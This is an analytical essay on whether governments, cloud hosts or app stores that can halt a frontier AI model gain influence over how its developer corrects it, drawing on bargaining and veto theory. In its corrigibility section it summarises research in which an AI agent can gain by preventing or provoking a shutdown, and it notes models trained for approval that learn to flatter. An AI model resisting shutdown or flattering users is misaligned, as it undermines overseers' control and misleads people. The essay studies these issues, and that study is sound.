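# Shutdown threats as leverage over AI developers

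## The power to halt a model and the power to correct it

Officials who find a dangerous flaw in an AI model can ask its developer to repair or withdraw it, but they cannot repair it themselves. In June 2026, the US government learned of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) for Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a less serious problem, a technique that had found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government then issued an export-control order, and the model stayed offline until Anthropic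 had trained a new safeguard.

The question is whether a party that can stop a model but not change it gains real authority over how the model changes by threatening to stop it unless the developer makes a particular fix. Halting power is the ability to stop a model from running, or to cut people off from it, and does not include the ability to change it. Correction authority is the ability to decide how a model changes and to make sure the change happens. A developer ordinarily has both powers, while a "halting party" has only halting power.

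Public debate in June 2026 was mostly about halting models. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* described a contest between companies and governments over who should be able to stop a powerful model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called that month for government to have the power to block or reverse a model's release when outside assessments found unacceptable risks. That power would not settle who designs the correction.

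### What a correction takes

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can copy the model, run it or retrain it. Customers who use a model over the internet send text and get text back, but the weights, as Rozenshtein points out, stay on the developer's servers. An outsider who wants to correct such a model therefore lacks the weights needed to retrain it.

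Retraining a model takes more than its weights. It also requires the data, the code, a method of scoring answers so that some become more likely than others, and tests for whether a change has damaged something else. It requires a large supply of specialised chips, and staff who know this particular model and remember what they have already tried on it. The staff are probably the hardest part for a government to replace.

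A poorly targeted halt can also take away some of the developer's power to correct the model. The June order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, and Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed for the fix. If a cloud company switched off all the computers a developer rents, it would stop the retraining as well as the service.

Fixes differ in how much effort they take and how deeply they change the model. The easiest is a usage rule, which restricts what customers may do without changing the model. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, purposeless cruelty towards its Claude models. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), the company will enforce the ban using the ability to end a conversation, which some Claude models have had since August 2025. Changing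 the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, is almost as easy. According to an article in Lawfare, these instructions can change rapidly.

A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, takes more resources. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but can greatly change what the public gets. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Classifiers in front of the public version diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Before Fable 5 returned, another classifier was added that blocked the jailbreak officials had seen.

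A developer can also remove a feature, such as the ability to browse the web or run code. The engineering may be trivial, but the product becomes less useful and the developer loses customers. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services, which Perez surveys, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service.

Retraining is the deepest form of correction because it changes the model's weights. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why a model already in use may need new goals. The developer may have specified the goal badly, as when a model trained to win users' approval learns to flatter them. The model may have learned the wrong goal from sound training examples, an error that appears only in unfamiliar conditions. Or the developer's preferences may have changed since release. A classifier could block some of the flattery,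 but the tendency to flatter would remain in the weights.

The depth of a fix also affects how well an outsider can check it. Usage rules are public, and after a developer adds a classifier, officials can retry the old jailbreak to see whether it still works. Retraining is much harder to judge from outside because a bad tendency may persist in cases that nobody thought to test. A party that can halt a model can therefore police shallow fixes more easily than deep ones, even when the fault is deep.

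### Who can halt a model

At least five kinds of organisation have some power to halt a model. They act at different points between the model and its users, and none of them can change the model itself from those points.

| Halting party | What it can switch off | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The rented computers on which a model runs or trains | The model's behaviour; copies that run on another host's machines |
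| Government | The developer's legal freedom to offer the model, to some users or to all | The weights; it can order a repair, but the developer's staff have to carry it out |
| App store | Listings, downloads and updates of an app built on the model | The model behind the app, which people can still reach through a website or another company's product |
| Network regulator (an authority that can make internet providers block a service) | The connection between the service and users in one country | The model, and access to it from everywhere else |
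| Payment firm | The developer's means of charging customers through that firm | The model, which runs for as long as the developer can pay for it some other way |

The cloud host is closest to the model, since its machines may hold the weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues for giving such companies a larger part in AI regulation, but the four roles it proposes for them do not include repairing a customer's model. Those roles are securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against violators.

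Most legally required halts also don't stop the model itself. Perez examined forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation. The other four restrict a service or its use, which closes one channel between the system and the world but leaves the system running. For example, the Chinese rules on human-like services require app stores to refuse or delist an offending app, but this doesn't affect the underlying model.

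All this assumes that the developer keeps its weights private. Once a developer has published them, a halting party can shut down one copy or one website, but other people can still run and retrain their own copies. A threat to halt puts pressure on the developer mainly when the developer controls the copies that matter.

### From refusing to choosing

A veto is the power to refuse what someone else proposes, which leaves the content of the proposal to them. Suppose a lease gives a landlord the right to approve the colour of a tenant's kitchen. The landlord can reject red and then orange, but if the landlord would like white, the tenant may never suggest it. A landlord who could choose the paint would be steering. Applied to AI, steering means choosing what a model becomes, and not only whether it runs.

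Now the landlord tells the tenant to paint the kitchen white or leave it as it is. The landlord can still only refuse, but the tenant may well paint it white. The tenant may also leave it bare, out of dislike for white or because they expect the landlord to give in. Or they may paint it cream and hope nobody notices the difference.

A conditional halt has the same structure. The halting party stops a model, or threatens to, and promises to let it run if the developer makes a specified fix. The question is whether this condition turns the power to block a model into something like the power to steer it.

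A threat to halt a model can lead its developer to correct it only under certain conditions. The developer must believe that the halting party will carry out the threat, usually because doing so would serve that party. The developer's outside option, which is what it has if the two sides reach no agreement, must be worse than making the fix. That option might be another host for a company facing a cloud host, and other markets for a company facing a national regulator. The developer must also believe that making the fix will prevent or end the halt, since a company that expects the halt to continue regardless has little reason to make the fix. Writers on strategy use the term "compellence" for using a threat to make someone act, and distinguish it from deterrence, which uses a threat to stop someone from acting.

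How much a party can steer a model by halting it also depends on what the party asks for. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Perez describes it, an authority that finds a system in breach of the rules must require its operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within fifteen working days at most. This is a conditional halt, but the operator decides how to comply, so the authority's power remains close to a veto with a deadline. An authority that demanded a particular classifier, or retraining until the model passed a particular test, would come much closer to steering, but it would also need to know enough about the model to ask for the right thing.

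### Corrigibility, and whose corrections count

The AI safety paper *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, the system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably it assists them. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the breakage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. The definition covers modification as well as shutdown, and Nayebi (2026) keeps both when restating it.

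Formal work has concentrated on shutdown, which Soares and colleagues call "a brute form of correction" and treat as a small model of the larger problem. In their set-up, an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises a quantity U. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N, the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals; if somebody does, U equals U_S, which rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that when the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent can gain by preventing the press, even if it has to give something up to do so. When the reward is too high, it can gain by provoking one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also build their variant of corrigibility, "shutdown instructability", around the off switch. An agent that shuts down reliably meets only part of the 2015 definition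 of corrigibility, because it might still resist a change to its goals.

In the 2015 model, the programmers can both halt the AI and correct it. A cloud host or a government can at most halt it, even if the AI is perfectly corrigible. Such an AI would accept any change its developer made, but the host or government would still have to get the developer to make the change it wanted.

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, sets out how the company wants Claude to treat this division. It names three kinds of "principals", whose instructions Claude should heed: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should not undermine the ability of legitimate principals to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down AI systems", within the limits of each one's role. Where principals disagree about safety,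 Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Government regulation is a legitimate outside influence on those processes, and Anthropic must comply with it. But the government is not itself a principal, so an official who wants Claude changed has to work through Anthropic. Physical control of the model confers no authority either, so Claude would not owe cooperation to someone who stole the weights and tried to correct it.

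### What the evidence can establish

Bargaining theory can identify when a developer should believe a threat and how large a concession the threat can win, but it cannot supply the numbers. Outsiders can only estimate how much a month offline would cost a developer, or how much embarrassment a government would accept to keep a popular model switched off, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

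Other industries have a longer record, including many recalls and threatened closures with known outcomes. Researchers can use these cases to learn how often firms give in and whether the regulator or the firm devised the remedy. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an inspector can usually see whether a mechanic has replaced a faulty part, but nobody can yet inspect a retrained model with the same confidence.

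The most relevant evidence comes from cases in which somebody blocked or dropped an AI model, but there are few of them, and it is hard to establish that a threat caused a developer to act. A developer that fixes a jailbreak after a threat might have fixed it anyway. Visible cases are also more likely to be recorded. Perez analysed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent, but cautions that a stop that quietly averts harm is less likely to enter the database. The bias is probably worse for threats, because when a developer gives in early there is no halt to report.

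Legal texts show what a party that can halt a model may demand and what penalties it can impose, but they are a poor guide to how much pressure it can apply in practice. Perez notes that the June directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The same summer, OpenAI delayed a model under protest at the government's request, which rested on voluntary agreements alone.

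## When a developer will believe a threat to halt

A halt hurts the party that imposes it as well as the developer. A cloud host loses a customer's fees, and a government faces complaints from businesses that relied on the AI model. A developer may therefore doubt the threat, or it may believe the threat but expect to lose less from the halt than from the fix. The small illustrative model below treats these two problems separately. Its numbers are invented, and none of the bargaining theorists discussed later proposed it.

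### The halting party's choice

Suppose an AI model has a flaw that does harm h for as long as nobody fixes it. A halt removes a share a of that harm and costs the halting party k. If the developer ignores the threat, the halting party has to decide whether to act on it. It gains a·h by halting and pays k, so without some further commitment it will halt only if

a·h > k

Suppose the harm, h, is 20 and the halting party's loss from a halt, k, is 15. If the halt removes all of the harm (a = 1), the halting party gains 20 and loses 15, so the developer should believe the threat. If users can get the same capability elsewhere and half of the harm continues as a result, a falls to 0.5. The halting party would then gain only 10 and still lose 15, and a developer who knows these figures can ignore the threat. The halting party breaks even at a = 0.75.

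Anthropic complained in June 2026 that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities, in effect claiming that *a* was small. The government halted the model anyway, so its officials either thought *a* was larger or had reasons for halting it that *a·h* does not include.

Developers seldom know such figures exactly. Suppose the developer knows that a·h is 20 but thinks k is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30. It then puts the chance of a halt at one half. If a drops from 1 to 0.75, the chance drops to a quarter, and at a = 0.5 it is zero.

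### The developer's choice

The developer earns V while the model runs. If the model is halted, the developer keeps a share s of V from other hosts or other countries. The fix costs c, which includes engineering and the loss of customers who leave because the corrected model is less useful. The developer expects a halt with probability p if it refuses to make the fix and probability r if it complies. The value of r may be above zero because the halting party could judge the fix inadequate, ask for more, or have wanted the model offline all along.

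A developer that refuses can expect V − p(1 − s)V. One that complies can expect V − r(1 − s)V − c. Compliance is therefore the better choice only if

c < (p − r)(1 − s)V

The right-hand side is the most the threat can make the developer spend. It equals what a halt would take away, (1 − s)V, times the reduction in the chance of a halt from complying, p − r. The table sets V at 100 and p at 0.5, and compares a safety classifier costing 8 with retraining costing 30.

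| Developer's position | s | r | Most it will spend | Classifier (8) | Retraining (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little revenue elsewhere; trusts the promise to stop | 0.2 | 0 | 40 | Makes it | Does it |
| Much revenue elsewhere; trusts the promise to stop | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | Makes it | Refuses |
| Little revenue elsewhere; doubts the promise to stop | 0.2 | 0.2 | 24 | Makes it | Refuses |

The developer builds the classifier in all three positions, so even a fairly weak threat can look successful if we check only whether the developer responded. Retraining is a stricter test, because the developer does it only when it has little revenue elsewhere and trusts the promise.

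A halting party that wants retraining would need to respond differently to the two refusals. When the developer keeps 80 percent of its revenue, a more believable threat is not enough, because the developer would spend at most 20 on retraining even if a halt were certain. The halting party would have to close some of the other outlets, probably by acting together with other hosts or governments. When the developer has little revenue elsewhere but doubts the promise, the halting party needs only to raise p above 0.575 or lower r below 0.125.

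Users' alternatives and the developer's alternatives have different effects. If a developer moves a halted model to another host, the harm and the revenue both move with it, so a falls and s rises. If users switch to a rival company's model, a falls but the developer still loses the revenue. A halt would then hurt the developer badly, but the halting party would have little reason to carry it out, so the threat depends on commitment.

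### Making the threat credible

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote mainly about nuclear strategy, describes threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before or after the other side acts (*The Strategy of Conflict*, 1980, first published in 1960). Such a threat works only if the threatener can change its own incentives so that it would have to carry the threat out. In the terms used above, suppose the halting party would lose b by backing down. The threat is then credible if a·h + b > k, and if a is 0.5, any b above 5 is enough. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* sort methods for making a threat credible into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs and manipulating risk.

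Schelling's example of reducing one's freedom is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A legislature could do something similar by making a suspension automatic when a developer misses a deadline. The rule would have to be precise because, as Schelling points out, any room for judgment lets both sides look for a way to avoid an outcome that neither wants. It would also have to be hard to waive, since a developer could lobby whoever can grant exemptions, just as the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet.

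Other bargaining theorists doubt that such commitments are often possible. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) assume that a player can dismiss the other side's claim that an offer is final unless that side would gain by acting on it.

Reputation is the more common way of changing future payoffs. Schelling contrasts a union that bargains with many employers with a company that deals only with that union. The union can argue that conceding to one employer would weaken it with all the others, and the company has no equivalent argument. A large cloud host or a national regulator resembles the union, since other developers will notice if it backs down. But a developer that operates in fifty countries can make the same argument, because conceding to one government invites requests from the rest. Staking a reputation also requires publicity. If nobody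 outside the negotiation knows what a halting party demanded, it can back down without losing face, and the developer knows this.

A party threatening a halt can also break a large threat into small ones. Schelling suggests that a donor is more believable when it threatens to cut aid a little after each misuse than when it threatens to end aid altogether. Each cut is small enough to carry out, and the early cuts are evidence about the later ones. Similarly, an app store could hold back updates before it delists an app, and a regulator could stop new sign-ups before it blocks a service. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes a case from June 1945. French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman stopped supplies to the French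 army until it withdrew. The French depended on those supplies and gave way.

The developer, too, can move in small steps. In Schelling's example, a child told to stay out of the water first dangles their feet in it, then stands up, then wades. A developer can offer a new usage rule, then a narrow classifier, then a slightly wider one. Each offer falls short of the demand, but by too little to justify a halt.

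The same chapter explains why compellence is harder than deterrence. A party can deter by setting up its defences and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to start doing the harmful thing and continue until the other side acts. It must therefore choose something it can bear for as long as the pressure takes to work. It also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that the target has no need to. For AI models, this favours demands for quick fixes. A developer may be able to add a classifier during a short halt, whereas a demand for retraining obliges the halting party to bear its own losses for longer.

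The threatened harm must also leave the target able to comply. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is, until the mate points out that a dead man cannot tell him. A cloud host that cut off the computers a developer needed for the repair would make much the same mistake.

### Leaving the halt partly to chance

Some threats work even though the threatener would not deliberately carry them out. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He argued that a limited war in Europe could deter the Soviet Union even if no American president would choose all-out war, because once fighting began neither side could be sure of controlling it. A threat of a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe is easier to believe than a threat of certain catastrophe, and if it fails, there is still a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding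 catastrophe. The threatener can raise the risk step by step, so the other side faces more danger the longer it holds out.

For AI, the uncertainty would come more from institutions than from accidents. An official who opens a formal investigation may lose control of it to a court, another agency or a minister who wants to look firm. Suppose the halting party with a = 0.5, which would lose 5 by halting, opens a review that has a 20 percent chance of ending in a halt, whatever that party would then prefer. Its expected loss is only 1. A developer with s = 0.2 that trusts that compliance would close the review would spend up to 16 to avoid the risk, which is enough for the classifier but not for the retraining.

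### The promise to stop

The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with an unspoken promise, "And if you stop I won't." Schelling gives both halves equal weight, because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. The compliance inequality represents the combined effect of the threat and the promise as the difference p − r. If r equals p, so that complying doesn't make a halt any less likely, the developer will spend nothing on the fix, however certain and painful the halt.

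A promise to hold off if the target complies is easier to believe in deterrence, because each day without an attack confirms it. In compellence, the target has to act before it learns whether the pressure will stop. Schelling notes that blackmailers have the same problem, since nobody can be sure that the first payment will be the last. A long record of keeping promises helps, but governments and hosts have had little time to build one in dealing with AI models.

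Some of what makes a threat frightening also weakens the promise not to halt a model once it is fixed. Schelling allows that a government may gain a little from seeming impulsive, but an impulsive halting party might halt a model after the fix as well as before it. Suppose its reputation raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and r from 0.2 to 0.6. With V at 100 and s at 0.2, the developer will spend 24 in both cases, so the halting party gains nothing from being more alarming.

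Promises need commitments just as threats do. Schelling points out that corporations value the right to be sued because nobody would lend to a company that courts could not force to repay. A cloud host can put its promise in a contract that the developer can sue to enforce. A government can publish the test that a model must pass and name the official who will lift the order, although it may not be able to bind another agency or its successors. Where nobody can enforce a promise, the two sides can make the exchange in small steps. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does, and who give it in instalments so that neither risks much at once. A regulator could likewise restore access for one group of users after each stage of a repair.

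A halt suits this kind of exchange better than most forms of pressure because the party that imposed it can reverse it. The weights survive, and the model can run again within hours of a decision to restart it, though customers who have moved to a competitor may not return as quickly.

### Bargaining while the model is offline

Once a halt has begun, both sides can gain by ending it. The developer recovers its revenue, and the halting party stops bearing its own losses from the halt. They must still agree how to divide that gain, and a more demanding fix gives more of it to the halting party. In Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, which Binmore and colleagues set out, the division can depend on patience alone.

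The two sides take turns proposing how to divide the gain from restarting, which is set at 1 in total. Bargaining ends when one side accepts the other's proposal. A side that refuses makes the next proposal one round later. Waiting makes any deal worth less, and each side's discount factor, δ, is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after a one-round delay. For a side whose δ is 0.90, a deal one round from now is worth 90 percent of the same deal today. A more patient side has a higher δ.

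Let x be the share that the halting party gets when it proposes, and y the share that the developer gets when it proposes. The halting party has to offer the developer as much as the developer could get by refusing and proposing y a round later, so 1 − x = δ(developer) × y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ(halting party) × x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ of the developer) / (1 − product of both δ)

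Rubinstein proved that, under his assumptions, this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out. The parties agree immediately, because each can foresee what would happen if they delayed.

Suppose the halting party proposes first and has a δ of 0.98, while the developer has a δ of 0.90. The halting party's share is 0.10 divided by 0.118, or about 0.85. If the two δ values are swapped, its share is 0.02 divided by 0.118, or about 0.17. Proposing first has far less effect than patience. With the original values, the halting party would still get about 0.83 if the developer proposed first.

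A developer is likely to be impatient if it has one product, large computing bills and competitors ready to take its customers. A government is also likely to be impatient if its agencies use the model every day. An app store that earns little from an app can wait almost indefinitely.

The exact fractions shouldn't be taken literally, because a different kind of loss from waiting produces a very different split. Binmore and colleagues also describe the case in which each side loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage. If the side that proposes first loses 0.01 a round and the other loses 0.02, the first proposer gets everything. If the two losses are swapped, it gets only 0.01. The outcome therefore depends on a difference that an outsider could hardly measure.

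Rubinstein's result also requires that the parties can divide the gain finely. Binmore and colleagues show that if two equally patient players must split a dollar in whole cents, and each has a δ above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Fixes to AI models come in much larger steps than cents. A developer can add a classifier or retrain the model, and there may be few options in between. If the parties can exchange offers within a day, so that each side loses almost nothing by refusing, their patience may not determine which fix they choose.

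### Why halts last

In Rubinstein's model, rational parties with full information agree immediately. Real halts can last days or weeks, partly because engineers need time to build and test a fix, and partly because neither side knows how long the other can hold out. In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), a player faces one of two types of opponent without knowing which, and the outcome depends on what that player believed at the start. A developer therefore has a reason to look unhurried, perhaps by announcing new business elsewhere, and officials have a reason to say they are in no rush.

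A deal can be delayed even when both sides are fully informed. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* analyses bargaining in which the parties also play a game against each other in each period without a deal. If they are patient enough, some equilibria include delay, and its length depends on the payoffs of that game, not on the discount factor. The two sides are rarely idle during a halt either. The developer may sue, brief journalists or move customers to an older model, and the halting party may widen or narrow the halt. How long the model stays offline could therefore depend as much on these moves as on how badly each side wants it back.

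### When another host or market improves the deal

A developer with somewhere else to go may get better terms, but bargaining theorists have found that this depends on how good the alternative is. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, argue that an outside option affects the deal only if the party holding it would really leave. They tested this prediction against the usual method, which treats the outside option as a guaranteed minimum and divides what remains, and their prediction performed well.

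Suppose both sides have a δ of 0.90 and the halting party proposes first. If the developer has no alternative, it gets about 0.47 of the gain. Now suppose it could leave the talks for another host, which would be worth 0.3 to it. The usual method would give the developer that 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65. In the strategic analysis it still gets 0.47, because a threat to leave for 0.3 is not credible when 0.47 is available. If the other host were worth 0.6, the threat would be credible, and the halting party would have to offer the developer 0.6.

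The developer can collect revenue that continues during the halt, the s of the earlier model, without leaving the talks. This revenue reduces what the developer stands to regain from restarting, and so what the halting party can bargain for, even if the developer would never move permanently.

An alternative can even harm the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. Buyers who value it little can show this by answering slowly. If the seller can break off and sell elsewhere, slow answers become risky for those buyers and stop working as a signal. Buyers who value the good highly then no longer accept every offer immediately, and the seller ends up worse off. Similarly, a government that could easily switch suppliers might find it harder to learn whether a developer's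 slow reply means the fix is costly.

The timing of an exit also matters. Binmore and colleagues assume that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. They report work by Shaked in which a party can instead leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. This allows several equilibria, and the threat that an offer is final is credible in only some of them. In practice, the strength of a developer's alternatives depends on how much it relies on particular hosts and stores, which varies a good deal.

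### Anger, politics and mistaken beliefs

All these models assume that the parties calculate well and care only about the immediate stakes. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of Schelling, objects that his approach to bargaining substitutes technical fixes and military force for political insight and diplomacy. The criticism is fair to the formulas but less fair to Schelling's own discussion, which often returns to pride and internal politics.

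Schelling observes that giving in to a demand for action is more conspicuous than giving in to a demand to hold back. The Soviet Union could say that it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but it could not say that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Pressure can therefore make a developer more reluctant to take the action demanded. In the table above, the developer with much revenue elsewhere will spend up to 10 and builds the classifier for 8. If its managers would also pay 3 to avoid being seen to surrender, the total is 11, which is over their limit, and they refuse. A private demand would reduce the humiliation, but it would also make it easier for the halting party to back down unnoticed.

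Anger can also make a threat more believable if the developer senses it, because an official who wants to punish a company may halt its model even when a·h is below k. The developer may also suspect that no fix would satisfy the official, which raises r.

Governments and companies are groups of people who may disagree about how to respond to a threat. Schelling notes that Japan's surrender in 1945 resulted as much from shifts of power within its government as from individuals changing their minds. A threat to halt a model could likewise strengthen a developer's safety staff, who already wanted the fix, or the executives who expect any concession to lead to more. The agency making the threat may want to settle but answer to a minister who has promised not to.

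Mistakes are the hardest of these to include in a formula. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) counts accidents and failures of self-control among the sources of risk in a nuclear crisis. Schelling describes a more ordinary error, in which each side commits itself publicly before learning that the other has done the same. On the same morning, a regulator might announce that the model stays offline until the developer retrains it, and the developer might announce that it will never retrain under pressure. Both would then like to escape their commitments, but each would prefer the other to concede. Schelling advises helping an opponent reinterpret its old position so that it can concede. The regulator might agree that a new classifier counts as a change to the model, or the developer might describe the retraining as an update it had already planned.

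## What a believed threat can obtain

If a developer is sure its model will go offline unless it makes a fix, the compliance inequality from the previous section gives the most it will spend. Several fixes may fall within that limit, and the developer and whoever makes the threat will usually disagree about which is best. Political scientists have studied the same kind of disagreement in elections and legislatures, where one side writes a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse it.

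### Who writes the proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed referendums on public spending. In Oregon, a school board needed voters' approval for any budget above an amount set by a legal formula. Voters could approve the board's figure or reject it and fall back to the legal amount, but they could not propose their own. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the board wanted to spend as much as possible, and showed that a lower fallback generally let it pass a larger budget. Voters who would prefer a modest budget may still approve a large one if rejecting it would leave very little money for schools.

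*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) sets out the same model for the US Congress and president. Each side has an ideal policy on a line and prefers policies closer to it. The president will sign any bill that is at least as close to his ideal as current law is, and Congress picks the one it likes best from those bills.

We can place the possible versions of an AI model on a similar line, from 0 (lax) to 1 (strict). In this example, where the numbers are again invented, the developer's ideal is 0.2 and the halting party's is 0.8. A halt has no place on the line because it is not a version of the model, but each side can compare it with a version it would dislike equally.

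If the developer writes the proposal, it needs to offer only enough to avoid a halt. Suppose a halt is as bad for the halting party as a version 0.4 away from its ideal. The halting party will then let any version at 0.4 or above run, so the developer chooses to offer 0.4 and the halting party accepts. The threat has moved the model from 0.2 to 0.4.

Now suppose the halting party writes the demand, and a halt is as bad for the developer as a version 0.7 away from its ideal of 0.2. The developer would accept any version up to 0.9 to avoid a halt, so the halting party asks for its own ideal, 0.8, and gets it. But if the halting party cannot tell a version at 0.5 from one at 0.8, the developer will build the one at 0.5, which it prefers, and report that it has complied.

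| Situation | Version that runs |
|---|---|
| Nobody threatens a halt | 0.2 |
| Developer proposes; a halt is as bad for the halting party as a version 0.4 from its ideal | 0.4 |
| Developer proposes; a halt is as bad for the halting party as a version 0.6 from its ideal | 0.2 |
| Halting party writes the demand; a halt is as bad for the developer as a version 0.7 from its ideal | 0.8 |
| The same, but the halting party cannot tell 0.5 from 0.8 | 0.5 |
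| Halting party writes the demand and can check; a halt is as bad for the developer as a version 0.3 from its ideal | 0.5 |

The third row describes a halting party that depends heavily on the model, such as a government whose agencies use it every day. It would accept the developer's favourite version rather than lose the model, so it wins nothing with its veto. In the last row, the developer can tolerate a halt fairly well, perhaps because it has other markets, and the halting party wins only 0.5 even with a perfectly drafted demand.

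A party that can halt a model cannot necessarily dictate terms to its developer. The developer can answer a demand for 0.8 with a counter-offer of 0.4, and if the party would rather accept 0.4 than continue the halt, it may have only a veto. To hold out for 0.8, it must be able to commit to refusing less, which some bargaining theorists think is seldom possible.

The halting party also has to know what to ask for. Officials who have seen a jailbreak know what the model did wrong, but may not know which change to its training would prevent it. They can partly avoid this problem by demanding a result instead of a method, for example that outside testers fail to extract certain instructions in a hundred hours of trying. The developer then chooses the method, but the halting party has still decided what the method must achieve.

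### Haggling over a fix

In the simplest version of the model, both sides know each other's preferences and the president never uses the veto. Congress can work out what he will sign and sends him nothing else. Cameron and McCarty point out that a rarely used veto may therefore be a powerful one. The same may be true of a power to halt AI models. They also report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that letting Congress make repeated offers changes nothing, as long as both sides are fully informed.

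Uncertainty changes this, as Cameron showed in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) for presidents who face a hostile Congress. A developer that believes a threat may still not know which versions the halting party would refuse. Suppose the halting party may be strict and refuse anything below 0.4, or may depend on the model so much that it would accept 0.2. The developer can safely offer 0.4, which is 0.2 from its ideal, or it can offer its ideal of 0.2 and risk a halt, which is as bad for it as a version 0.7 away. Offering 0.2 is better if the developer thinks the chance of a strict party is below two in seven, or about 29 percent. Some halts will therefore happen because a developer wrongly guessed that the halting party would accept its offer.

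After a halt, the developer may conclude that the other side is strict and raise its offer to 0.4. That possibility gives a dependent halting party a reason to bluff. Suppose a halt is as bad for that party as a version 0.7 from its ideal. If it accepts 0.2, it gets a version 0.6 from its ideal. If it halts the model and the bluff works, it gets a version 0.4 away, but if the talks collapse, the halt remains in place. Leaving aside the party's losses during the talks, bluffing is its better choice unless the chance of collapse is above two thirds. A developer that expects such bluffs will learn less from a halt and may not raise its offer.

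In a similar example from Cameron and McCarty, a moderate president immediately signs a bill he dislikes only if a veto has at least a 60 percent chance of ending the bargaining. They also note that Congress sometimes passes a bill it expects the president to veto, in order to make him look extreme to voters. A government could likewise make a demand it expects a developer to refuse, if a public refusal would help the government more than compliance would.

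When the halting party writes the demands, the developer's secrets matter instead. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who is unsure what the other side wants and cannot commit to future proposals. If both are patient, the proposer may lose most of its advantage, because the other side can refuse and wait for a milder proposal. Under some conditions, though, there are also outcomes in which the proposer does as well as if it could commit. An official who can write the demand is therefore not assured of 0.8, even with a perfect test for it.

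Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, examined 443 bills that Congress sent to US presidents between 1945 and 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress conceded nothing on 33 of the threatened bills, conceded partly on 63, and conceded fully on 10. The sample deliberately overrepresents vetoed bills, so these counts are not success rates. After correcting for this, Cameron and colleagues estimate that 53 percent of threatened bills ended with Congress making a partial concession and the president signing the bill.

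A president cannot write the bill, and his veto threats usually win part of what he asks for. This looks more like the developer's offer of 0.4 than the halting party's demand of 0.8. The president does have one advantage over most parties that can halt an AI model, because he can read the bill before he signs it.

### Who knows enough to decide

A party that halts an AI system may have the right to decide what the fix should be but still leave the decision to the developer, because the developer knows more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its example is a company whose shareholders have limited control over the board, which the executives may dominate.

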